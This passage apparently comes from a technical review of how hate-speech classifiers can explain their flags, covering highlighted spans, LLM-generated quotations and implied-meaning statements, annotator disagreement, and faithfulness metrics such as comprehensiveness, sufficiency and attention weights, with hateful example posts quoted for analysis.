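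A better classifier doesn't necessarily give better highlights. BERT was much better than the BiLSTM at telling toxic comments from others (96.1 against 90.9 on a measure where guessing scores 50), but its attention matched the human markings less well. Its highlighting score of 49.1 was only a few points above that of a program that marks nothing. The highlighting scores measure plausibility, or how well the highlights match the human markings, so they don't show why BERT's match was poor. BERT may have relied on different words than people marked, or its attention weights may be a poor record of the words it relied on.

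### Asking a language model to quote

A chatbot can copy out the hateful words in a post without being trained on posts where such words are marked, and ordinary code can then find and highlight them. The chatbot may paraphrase or invent a quotation, so the code should reject any quotation that does not appear in the post.

*SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate version for English and Chinese. The system splits a post into parts, each about one target. It then prompts a language model three times about each part, as a victim of the attack, as a moderator, and as a bystander who knows the local culture and slang. Each answer must name the target, quote the words that support the judgement, and label the attack as harmful or not. The system discards answers whose quotations it can't find in the text, groups similar answers, and keeps the ones with the best support.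 For the invented post, it might return "People from [group]" as the target, "are vermin and should leave" as the quotation, and "harmful" as the label.

On 800 English posts, the system scored 18.68 out of 100 when the target, quotation and label all had to match the human answer exactly. It used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The same model given a single plain request scored 11.06. The score for the quotations alone rose only from 46.48 to 47.96, so most of the gain came from identifying targets and matching them with the right quotation and label.

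Lyu and colleagues say the main remaining error is quoting too much text. In the Chinese results, the quotations scored 21.03 when they had to match exactly and 56.85 when overlapping ones earned credit, which suggests how much this error affects the exact-match score. The wider quotations may be good enough for moderators, but an author who sees half a sentence in red learns less about which word to change.

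The method is also slow. The English run took 499 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, or about 37 seconds per post, which is too long for someone waiting to publish a comment. Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the system's output for Qwen3-14B, and it scored almost as well, at 18.50.

A model can learn to quote more precisely if it trains on marked examples. In *REMEDy*, Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 prompts of the kind people send to chatbots, about half of them unsafe. Harmful acts and their targets are marked in the unsafe prompts. Some safe prompts also have words marked that only look dangerous, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

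The researchers counted a span as correct if the words it shared with the human span made up at least half of all the words in either. For example, if the human span were "should leave", then "and should leave" would pass because the spans share two of the three words. Under this generous rule, Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, general-purpose models that saw only a few examples, scored 0.64 and 0.63. Gemma2-9b, a much smaller model, scored 0.84 after training on REMEDy. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so current ones may need less training.

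The rule allows for familiar errors in where a span ends. In one prompt, the annotators marked "take advantage of marginalised groups in a business setting", and the model left out the last four words. In another, the model's span continued into a clause that the annotators had not marked.

REMEDy contains prompts, and people don't write to chatbots as they write to each other, so Piano and colleagues also tested their models on HateXplain's posts. The best model found 70 percent of the human spans by the half-overlap rule and 95 percent when an overlap of one-tenth was enough. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers reported only recall, which doesn't penalise extra highlighting. In a typical HateXplain post of 23 words, a program could highlight the whole post and pass the one-tenth test for any human span of three words or more.

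### Does the quoting model make the decision?

In both of these systems, the same model supplies the label and the words, but that alone doesn't make the words a reliable explanation. Piano and colleagues ask their models for the label first and the spans second. A language model writes its answer in order, so if it follows the instructions, it has already written the label when it begins to choose the spans. The spans might still reflect what produced the label, or they might be a plausible justification added afterwards. Human raters gave the spans 2.89 out of 3 for what Piano and colleagues call "faithfulness", but they were judging whether the spans justified the label, which is closer to plausibility in the sense used here.

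*REMEDy* also contains a simpler design that does tie the highlight to the flag. Piano and colleagues trained two small taggers, GLiNER and NuNER, to find harmful spans. A fixed rule flags the prompt if the tagger finds at least one such span and otherwise lets it through, so the flag depends only on the spans. The design doesn't explain why the tagger marked those words, but the prompt's author can at least be sure that they caused the flag. The taggers were nearly as accurate as the larger models at separating safe from unsafe prompts, with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 compared with 0.98 for Gemma2-9b.

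A system of this kind can flag a post only if it can mark a hateful phrase in it, so it would miss a post that is hateful as a whole but contains no such phrase.

### What platforms and public tools return

At the end of 2026, few ready-made services mark hateful words. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, does not return spans.

Perspective API still runs and can return spans, but it closes at the end of the year, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement. A 2020 version of Google's technical definition of the service includes an optional setting that returns a separate score for each part of a comment, along with the part's start and end positions. The setting works only if the underlying model can score parts separately. According to peRspective, an independent R package for using the service, the parts are whole sentences. Perspective could therefore direct a moderator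 to the worst sentence in a long comment, but it would highlight the whole of the invented post.

In a Discourse forum thread about the closure, worried site owners were advised to use a general language model with automation instead. Such a model can quote words, but the site owner has to write instructions for it to do so and check the quotations.

Twitch, the live-streaming platform, gives moderators something close to a highlight. Its AutoMod filter holds suspicious chat messages until a moderator approves or rejects them. Twitch's developer guide, *Subscription Types*, describes the notification that a moderator's software receives. The first version gave the category and level of the problem. The second adds the start and end positions of one or more stretches of text. *EventSubAutoModMessageAutoMod*, part of the documentation for the independent code library Twurple, explains that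 these stretches "caused the message to be caught".

Neither guide explains how AutoMod picks the stretches of text, so they could come from a tagger, an attribution method or a word list. But when a message contains a term the streamer has banned, the notification gives the position of that term, which is the actual reason for holding the message.

A user whose message AutoMod has held gets less information. The notification they receive, described by Twurple's *EventSubChannelChatUserMessageHoldEvent*, includes the text of the message but not the category or the positions of the flagged words.

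## What if no single phrase is hateful, or readers mark different words?

"You're smart for a girl" contains no offensive word. "Smart" is praise, and "for a" and "girl" are ordinary words. The insult comes from the combination, because "for a girl" sets a lower standard and so implies that girls are not usually smart.

Highlighting words can't explain what a sentence implies. Marking "girl" suggests that the author's mistake was to mention girls. Marking the whole sentence only tells the author that something in it is wrong. Marking "for a girl" is probably the best choice, since cutting those words leaves a plain compliment, but an author who meant the remark kindly may still not see the problem.

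In *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues define implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or person. Some of it sounds friendly. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes "benevolent" sexism, with the example "Women should be cherished and protected by men." Software that looks for hostile language can easily miss such remarks. According to *#ContextMatters* (2021), Perspective API was not designed to find such slights, many of which use positive words.

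### How much hate has no span?

For the dataset behind NACL and HateNorm, Masud and colleagues started with 4,423 posts that earlier datasets had labelled hateful. They left out 1,396 (32 percent) because the posts either had no apparent hateful span or were too mild. They don't say how many posts fell into each group, and the groups probably overlap. Their guidelines gave the lowest intensity scores, 1 to 3, to posts that used dark humour or implicit hateful terms, so a post could count as mild just because it was implicit, however much it hurt the people it was about.

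HateNorm used only the other 3,027 posts, so it measures how well programs find explicit hate. The winning score of 0.58 doesn't show how well they would handle implicit hate such as "you're smart for a girl". Explicit hate doesn't have to include a slur. In one example from Masud and colleagues, a joke ends by regretting that men can't shoot women, and the marked span is "Can't shoot them". None of those words is an insult, but they refer openly to violence.

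The 32 percent does not reliably show how common implicit hate is, and other datasets give very different figures. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) chose half of their 10,000 Persian tweets at random and the other half to cover the full range of a hate classifier's scores. Only 7 percent of the hateful tweets were implicit. ElSherief and colleagues instead collected tweets from American hate groups and filtered out those containing known swear words and slurs. Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate and 933 as explicit.

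Bokaei and colleagues asked people to highlight implicit hate. Their annotators marked the shortest passage that justified the label, even if that was a whole clause. One tweet asks some clerics what colour of rope they would prefer. The question implies that they should be hanged, but no word in it is hateful alone. A version of Llama 3 trained on the dataset classified the tweet as harmless. The model scored 58 out of 100 at finding the marked words in explicit hate and 14 in implicit hate.

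Llama 3 is an old model, and it had few implicit tweets to learn from. A newer model may well find the right clause. But highlighting the question about the rope would explain the flag only to readers who already understood the allusion.

### Writing out the implied meaning

The obvious alternative is to say in a sentence what the post implies. ElSherief and colleagues built the first large dataset for doing this with implicit hate in general, extending earlier work on stereotypes. They sorted implicit hate into six types:

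| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Grievance of a majority group | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist." |
| Incitement | Praise for a "white brotherhood" |
| Claims of inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." |
| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Asking someone to tell Black people in a city to stop killing one another |
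| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." |

For each of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, two annotators named the target and wrote a short statement of the implied meaning. Each statement described what a group "are" or "do". For "you're smart for a girl", the target would be girls and the statement might be "girls are less intelligent".

ElSherief and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce the target and statement from the tweet alone. Its statements scored 75.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the closer of the two human versions, and 58.9 on average across both. The researchers suggest showing people the implied meaning of a post before they publish it, so that they might reconsider, but did not test this.

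One of ElSherief and colleagues' examples is a tweet complaining that white people will soon not be a majority anywhere. The annotators named minorities as the target and wrote that they "want to take over the world". GPT-2 generated whites as the target and a statement that they had been driven out of the country. The researchers count this as a good match because it describes the other side of the same complaint. But a user who was shown this output as the reason for a flag would be wrongly told that the post attacked white people.

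Even a correct statement can leave out the steps that lead to it. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) discusses a pun in which "dark" humour "picks cotton". The human note explains the pun as saying that Black people are slaves, but a reader also needs to know that "dark" refers to skin colour and that cotton-picking refers to American slavery. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out such steps for thousands of posts and trained smaller models on them. These models classified posts a little more accurately than models trained on the short human notes. GPT-4 also preferred their explanations, but it judged only 50 posts, all of which every model had classified correctly.

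A more detailed explanation has more chances to be wrong. GPT-3.5 correctly explained the reference to slavery in a joke that white people own pets because they can no longer own people, but then wrote that the joke perpetuated a harmful stereotype about white people. The annotators thought the joke implied that Black people were inferior or should be slaves.

Sometimes the missing information is outside the post, so highlighting words in the post can't supply it. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) studied Italian Facebook comments on news articles. One article proposed Elena Cecchettin, whose sister had been murdered by an ex-boyfriend, as woman of the year. A commenter replied that dignified relatives keep silent. Without background information, Llama 3.1 generated the explanation that women "are exploited to attract audiences and attention". After the system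 found the Wikipedia page on the murder, the explanation became "Women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified."

When the instructions were in English, adding only the headline raised the share of misogynistic comments the model detected from 77 to 89 percent. Every comment in the test was misogynistic, so we can't tell whether the headline also caused false alarms. Two of the paper's authors compared the explanations without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred those based on retrieved information for the Italian comments and for a set of English posts.

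### Explanations built on word lists

*Explain the Flag* uses dictionaries to keep its explanations accurate. It takes derogatory terms from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, and lists 3,904 in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings and names the characteristic it attacks, such as religion or disability.

When a post contains a listed term, a language model reads the term's entry and decides whether the author used the term hatefully. In a separate check without the list, the model judges whether the post attacks people because of their identity. The system flags the post if either check finds hate speech, and combines the two explanations if both do.

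With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, the process that uses word lists caught 29 percent of the hateful English posts, the process without them caught 76 percent, and together they caught 89 percent. The lists help, but mostly with posts that contain a derogatory term, where a highlight would already work fairly well. "You're smart for a girl" contains no listed term, so any explanation of it would come from the process without word lists.

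Eighteen people from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights, or their collaborators, labelled 1,600 tweets. They also rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 for content (how well they showed why the post was hate speech) and fluency (how well written they were).

| Language | Claude: content | Claude: fluency | Llama-based model: content | Llama-based model: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
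| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

These are good ratings for English and French. The Greek results are more worrying because a quarter of Claude's flags were wrong. Explanations of wrong flags scored lower for content but could still read well, and they tended to include irrelevant details to justify the decision. Raters also said that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was. A well-written explanation gives someone whose harmless post was flagged little sign that the system made a mistake.

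None of these ratings shows whether an explanation gives the model's actual reason. Crescenzi and colleagues rate "faithfulness", but they mean whether the post and the retrieved evidence support the explanation. Like Piano and colleagues' models, the word-list process in *Explain the Flag* gives its decision before its explanation. The explanation must also borrow the dictionary's wording and leave out the model's reasoning from before the decision, so the post's author doesn't see it.

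A sentence is still the better format for implicit hate, because people can dispute it if it is wrong. When a platform writes "this implies that girls are usually less intelligent", the author can accept that reading or object to it. With only "for a girl" highlighted, the author has to guess the accusation before answering it.

### How much do people agree on the words?

Even when a post contains hateful words, people often disagree about which ones they are. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement figures for two datasets with marked words. HateXplain is Mathew and colleagues' collection of Twitter and Gab posts, and HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

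| Dataset | Annotators per post | Alpha for marked words | Alpha for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| HateBRXplain | 2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much people disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers each mark 20 words in a text of 100. If they chose at random, they would disagree on about 32 words. If they disagree on 16, alpha is 1 − 16/32, or 0.5. Their raw agreement of 84 percent is misleadingly high because most of it comes from words like "the" that neither would ever mark.

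So HateXplain's annotators disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. Muscato and colleagues also divided the number of words that two people both marked by the number that either marked. This ratio averaged 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain. The Brazilian annotators may have agreed more because they were experts and only had to decide whether a comment was offensive.

Annotators agree less about which words to mark when the hate is implicit. On a similar scale, agreement among Bokaei and colleagues' annotators was 0.64 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate. They had particular trouble with cultural and historical references, mainly because some recognised an allusion that others missed.

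### Merging several people's marks

Most datasets combine the annotators' marks into one highlight. A majority vote keeps the words that more than half of them marked, while a union keeps every word that anyone marked. A graded highlight shades each word according to how many people marked it. Suppose three readers agree that "you're smart for a girl" is sexist but mark different words:

| Reader or method | Highlight |
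|---|---|
| Reader A | You're smart **for a girl** |
| Reader B | You're smart for a **girl** |
| Reader C | You're **smart for a girl** |
| Majority vote | You're smart **for a girl** |
| Union | You're **smart for a girl** |
| Graded | "girl" dark (3 of 3), "for a" medium (2 of 3), "smart" light (1 of 3) |

The majority vote gives the most useful result here. The union marks almost the whole sentence. The graded version records the most information, but its darkest word is "girl", so an author might conclude that the platform objects to any mention of girls.

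Majority voting can also leave the highlight blank. If one reader had marked only "smart", another "for a" and the third "girl", no word would have a majority, even though all three found the post sexist.

A majority vote on which words to highlight can miss a post's plainest insult. One real post from HateXplain attacks supporters of immigration, calling them "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and the third labelled it offensive. Only the third marked "idiot", so a majority vote would highlight "immigration" and "islamic" but not "idiot".

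Masud and colleagues partly resolved such disagreements by keeping any abusive words or racial slurs that only one of their two annotators had marked. In the rare cases where a third annotator could not settle a disagreement, they dropped the post. Dropping these posts makes the dataset cleaner, but it also means HateNorm never tested programs on the posts that divided people most.

When only one annotator marks a word, the mark may be a mistake, which a majority vote rightly removes. But if that annotator recognises a reference to a historical massacre and the other two don't, the vote discards the mark of the only person who understood the post. Muscato and colleagues warn that a single majority view can silence the people best placed to notice subtle harm. They favour keeping graded marks, which also often helped when they trained classifiers.

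Readers also disagree about words that a model highlights. Muscato and colleagues showed five people a post joking that girls had better be joining the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model had highlighted "real", "women" and several other words, but not "sandwiches", which carries the stereotype. The five people rated how sensible the highlighting was on a scale from 1 to 5. Two gave it 4, and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1. For a post with an explicit slur, four gave the highlighting 4 and one gave it 3. The researchers chose these two posts to illustrate disagreement and agreement, so the ratings don't show how often either occurs.

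### What should a flagged user see?

Merged marks combine readers' opinions, so they can't explain a classifier's flag, and a platform that shows them should say whose opinion they represent.

For rewording, a short highlight with a one-sentence explanation would probably serve most authors best. The platform could mark "for a girl" and add, "Some readers may take this to mean that girls are usually less intelligent." That way, the platform predicts how people will react without claiming to know what the author intended. For a slur, it makes sense to mark the word even if only one annotator did, as Masud and colleagues do.

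Graded shading seems better suited to researchers, and perhaps to moderators, than to authors. An author could easily take a darker colour to mean a more serious offence or higher classifier confidence, when it only means that more people marked the word. "Two of three readers marked this phrase" would be clearer, but a platform can say that only if three people have read the post. For a new post, it usually has only a model's prediction of what readers would mark.

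## How can we test whether a highlight shows what the classifier used?

The usual test is to remove the highlighted words, run the classifier again and see how far its confidence falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into two measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark (a shared set of data and scoring rules) for tasks such as judging film reviews and checking factual claims. ERASER doesn't include hate speech detection, but its measures work for any classifier that gives a probability, and hate speech researchers now commonly use them.

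### Removing the highlight, then keeping only the highlight

Let x be the post, r the highlighted words, and m the probability that the classifier gives to the verdict it reached on the whole post. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlighted words makes the classifier less confident. Sufficiency is low if the classifier stays almost as confident when given only those words.

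Suppose a new classifier gives the invented post, "People from [group] are vermin and should leave", a probability of 0.90. Without "vermin" the probability is 0.80, and without the group's name it is 0.30. The other made-up scores in the table complete the example:

| Highlight | Score without it | Score for it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vermin" | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
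| "[group]" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "[group]" and "vermin" | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

The group's name does well on both measures and "vermin" does badly on both, so the name is the more faithful highlight, even though most people would find "vermin" more convincing. The name also exposes a bias. The fall to 0.30 doesn't prove the bias by itself, because an insult has to target a protected group to count as hate speech. The better evidence is that the name alone scores 0.85 and that removing the insult hardly changes the score.

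The negative sufficiency in the last row means that the classifier scores the two words higher than the whole post, so something in the rest of the post lowered the score. Lower sufficiency is better, so this counts as an excellent result, but the highlight leaves out the context that lowered the score. For example, if "[group] are vermin" scores 0.97 alone and "My boss says [group] are vermin and I'm sick of it" scores 0.70, the sufficiency is −0.27. In practice the negative values can be tiny, and Muscato and colleagues report averages between −0.01 and −0.04 for several hate-speech classifiers.

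Negative comprehensiveness is a clearer warning. It means that the classifier became more confident after losing the words that supposedly explained its verdict.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. If a post contains two slurs and either would be enough for a flag, highlighting just one gives a sufficiency near zero, which is good, and a comprehensiveness near zero, which is bad. If the author deletes only the highlighted slur, the post will be flagged again.

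### Matching people's marks is a different test

ERASER also includes three measures of plausibility. Suppose annotators marked "vermin" and "should leave" in the invented post.

- **Token F1** compares the highlight with the human marks word by word. Highlighting only "vermin" gives perfect precision but finds one of the three marked words, so F1 is 0.50.
- **Overlap F1**, usually called IOU F1, counts spans that overlap by more than half, much as Piano and colleagues did. "Vermin" matches one of the two human spans, which gives 0.67.
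- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for attributions that nobody has yet turned into a highlight. It summarises precision as the threshold falls and more words pass it. The score is 1 if every marked word has a higher attribution than every unmarked one.

Highlighting only "[group]" scores zero on the first two measures, but AUPRC can be respectable even when the group's name is ranked first. If the attributions rank "[group]" first, followed by "vermin", "should" and "leave", precision is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 at the three marked words. One common way to calculate the area is to average these figures, which gives 0.64.

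None of these calculations contains m, so anyone with the highlight and the human marks can do them without running the classifier. The results can't show what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human judgements or human-provided correct answers to test faithfulness. They add that an explanation should work for a classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags a news report, even a faithful highlight would match no human marks.

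Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to tests of whether highlights help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because they could recognize a mistake from the highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its output.

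In real data too, the highlights that best match human marks are not always the ones that best show what the classifier used. On ERASER's film reviews, attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME did (AUPRC of 0.42 against 0.28), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found no correlation between overlap with human marks and faithfulness in three language models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. With about 400 examples per model, it could have missed a weak correlation, but not a strong one.

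### Is deleting words a fair test?

Deleting the group's name leaves a broken sentence, probably unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Many researchers have therefore worried that the classifier's confidence falls because the sentence is broken, not because the name is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained classifier, the change in the words clearly caused the change in the score. Their own objection is that training taught the classifier nothing about such fragments, so its scores for them depend partly on accidents, such as its random starting values. People expect a highlight to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, so a test that partly measures accidents will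 mislead them.

Their remedy is to include fragments in the training. For each training text, the researchers add a copy with the same label but with 50 to 95 percent of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The method suits a platform that is building its own classifier, but it is little use to an outside auditor, who usually can't retrain the classifier and wants to know about the one already in use.

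An auditor can replace the highlighted words instead of deleting them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs insert a neutral placeholder, which keeps the text the same length. But the classifier may never have seen the placeholder in training either, so this only partly solves the problem.

Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20 percent of words that an attribution method ranked highest, then either deleted the rest or replaced them with real words from other texts. They did the same with 50 random highlights of equal length and counted how often the method's highlight preserved more of the model's confidence, which should be about half the time for a useless method.

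The choice between deletion and replacement sometimes reversed the result. For one Llama 3.2 model judging pairs of sentences, attention beat random highlights 86 percent of the time with deletion and 43 percent with replacement. In five of 28 combinations of model and task, the choice determined whether attention met the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. Deletion tended to give higher results on short texts, while replacement usually did on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little of it intact.

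Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting a highlight more when they agree. That seems sensible, since their replacements aren't natural either. In their illustration, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

Comparing with random highlights is at least as important, because broken text affects real and random highlights alike. When words were deleted, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. A related test removed steps from models' written reasoning instead of words from a text. For one model, removing the supposedly important steps beat random removal only 20 percent of the time, even though its comprehensiveness score was high, at 0.86.

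### How many words should count?

A highlight of the whole post always has a sufficiency of zero. If the classifier gives empty text a score of 0.05, this highlight also has a comprehensiveness of 0.85, better than anything in the first table. Such a highlight is useless as an explanation, so the measures are meaningful only for comparing highlights of similar length.

For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to choose how many words to test. One is to highlight as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to test the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words separately and average the results. They designed the second for documents that can run to thousands of words. In an eight-word post, the first three settings all select one word if the program rounds up, so the average depends heavily on the top-ranked word.

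*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) changes the same number of distinct words or word pieces for every type of explanation it compares. It also counts changed verdicts instead of measuring falls in confidence. If the invented post needs a score of 0.50 to be flagged, removing "vermin" leaves the flag in place and removing "[group]" clears it. Counting changed verdicts is closer to what a flagged author wants to know, but it treats a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 as no effect.

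Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, found that longer highlights generally got higher scores but became harder to distinguish from random ones. A long random highlight is likely to include some important words. Choosing the length with the best score could therefore make the test less trustworthy.

Soft perturbation doesn't require a highlight of fixed length. It sets to zero a random share of the numbers that represent each word, depending on the word's attribution. To measure soft comprehensiveness, it removes about 80 percent of the numbers for a word with an attribution of 0.8, and about 10 percent for a word with an attribution of 0.1. To measure soft sufficiency, it keeps those percentages instead of removing them.

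This test uses every attribution score, so it can distinguish between two methods that pick the same top words but weight them differently. It also avoids deleting whole words. But it can't grade a plain highlight made by a person or a span tagger, because such a highlight has no scores.

Zhao and Aletras checked the measures by giving each one a real attribution and a random one for the same text, and counting how often it rated the real one as more faithful:

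| Measure | Whole words | Soft perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft perturbation did better on both, but these results are poor, since a coin toss would score 0.5. Ties count as failures, which may explain part of the shortfall. The check also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which Basu and Chakraborty's results give reason to doubt, at least for gradients. If some real attributions were less faithful than random ones, a good measure would score them lower, and the check would count that as a failure.

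### Why scores for different classifiers are hard to compare

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the problem with two tiny classifiers that simply add up a contribution from each of four words. The first classifier's contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both give the text a total of 1.0, and in both cases we know the true attributions exactly. Removing the most important words first has this effect:

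| Words removed | Fall in first classifier's score | Fall in second classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second classifier gets the better score, although both explanations are perfect. Its sufficiency is also better, at 0.35 against 0.50. The only difference is that the second classifier relies mostly on one word. This is awkward for hate speech detection, because a classifier that reacts to little except a group's name could look easier to explain faithfully than one that weighs the whole sentence.

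The best possible score also depends on how the classifier combines words. Edin and colleagues built one classifier in which either word of a pair was enough and another that needed both. The best possible comprehensiveness was 0.60 for the first and 0.925 for the second. Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that deletion tests assume each word contributes independently, which is rarely true of language. For example, "vermin" means something different after a group's name than after "The barn is full of".

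Edin and colleagues' solution is to compare each score with the worst and best scores possible for that classifier and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both perfect explanations in the table then get a comprehensiveness of 1. To find the exact limits, a program has to remove the words in every possible order. Eight words have 40,320 possible orders, and the 23 words of a typical HateXplain post have more than 10²², so for longer texts the researchers search only the most promising orders.

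The correction matters for real classifiers. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, and normalising changed which models appeared most faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without normalising the scores.

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler correction, dividing each score by the score for random attributions. Researchers haven't settled on one approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, so two papers that both report faithfulness may have measured different things.

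### Necessary words and sufficient words

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, designed a test specifically for hate speech. They give each word two scores:

necessity = probability that the flag disappears when the word changes

sufficiency = probability that the flag remains when the word stays and other words change

Here a high sufficiency means the word tends to trigger a flag whatever surrounds it. ERASER's scale is reversed, so a low score means the highlighted words alone are enough for the prediction.

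Their example is "I hate women". A good classifier should treat "women" as necessary, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But it shouldn't treat "women" as sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless.

To estimate the scores, the researchers blank out random sets of words and have a language model fill each gap with one to seven words or word pieces. They trained this model only on text that people had labelled harmless, because otherwise it might add a new insult beside a group's name and make the name appear to have caused the flag. The blanks always include the tested word when measuring necessity and never include it when measuring sufficiency. The program makes enough versions to test each word about 100 times. Replacements for "women" included "crying" and "surprises". The sentences are more natural than those left by deleting words, but their quality falls with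 more gaps.

The researchers tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets named here after their first authors. For each dataset, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and another learned to detect abuse in general, which needn't target a protected group. The table gives the average sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences, followed by the share of neutral or positive sentences about each group that the classifier wrongly flagged:

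| Classifier | "Women": sufficiency | "Women": wrongly flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

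When a group's name had high sufficiency in hateful sentences, the classifier often wrongly flagged harmless sentences about that group, such as "I love [group]". The scores therefore helped predict these mistakes, but only roughly. Sufficiency was similar for "women" (0.71) and "Muslims" (0.74), yet the rates of wrong flags were 36 and 78 percent. The test sentences also came from short templates, and real posts are messier.

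For the Founta hate classifier, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much" but only 0.20 when the sentence was about Muslims. Changing "disgust" usually cleared the flag on the sentence about women but seldom did on the one about Muslims, which shows the classifier's bias.

Low necessity predicted a different mistake, flagging harsh remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity for both groups' names, flagged 37 percent of these remarks. The Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest necessity, flagged none.

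A single attribution score can miss these differences. LIME gave "Muslims" an average score of about zero for the Davidson hate classifier, which wrongly flagged 78 percent of harmless sentences about Muslims. SHAP, another attribution method, gave the word almost the same score for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although their false positive rates were 78 and 22 percent. Of Balkır and colleagues' two scores, sufficiency is more useful to an auditor looking for bias, but an author who wants to clear a flag needs to know which words are necessary.

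### Can attention weights explain a verdict?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that highlighting words with high attention weights is misleading. They mostly studied BiLSTMs, older networks that read text in both directions, and ran two kinds of test.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the word rankings agreed only modestly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention matched gradients much more closely, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.69. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement was lower in the BiLSTM because it combines information from different words before it assigns attention weights. Its numbers for "vermin" already contain information from the surrounding words, so some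 of the weight on "vermin" may belong to "[group]".

The second test changed the weights but left the rest of the network unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. In one film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the network's confidence that the review was negative stayed the same. They concluded that we can't say the network classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste".

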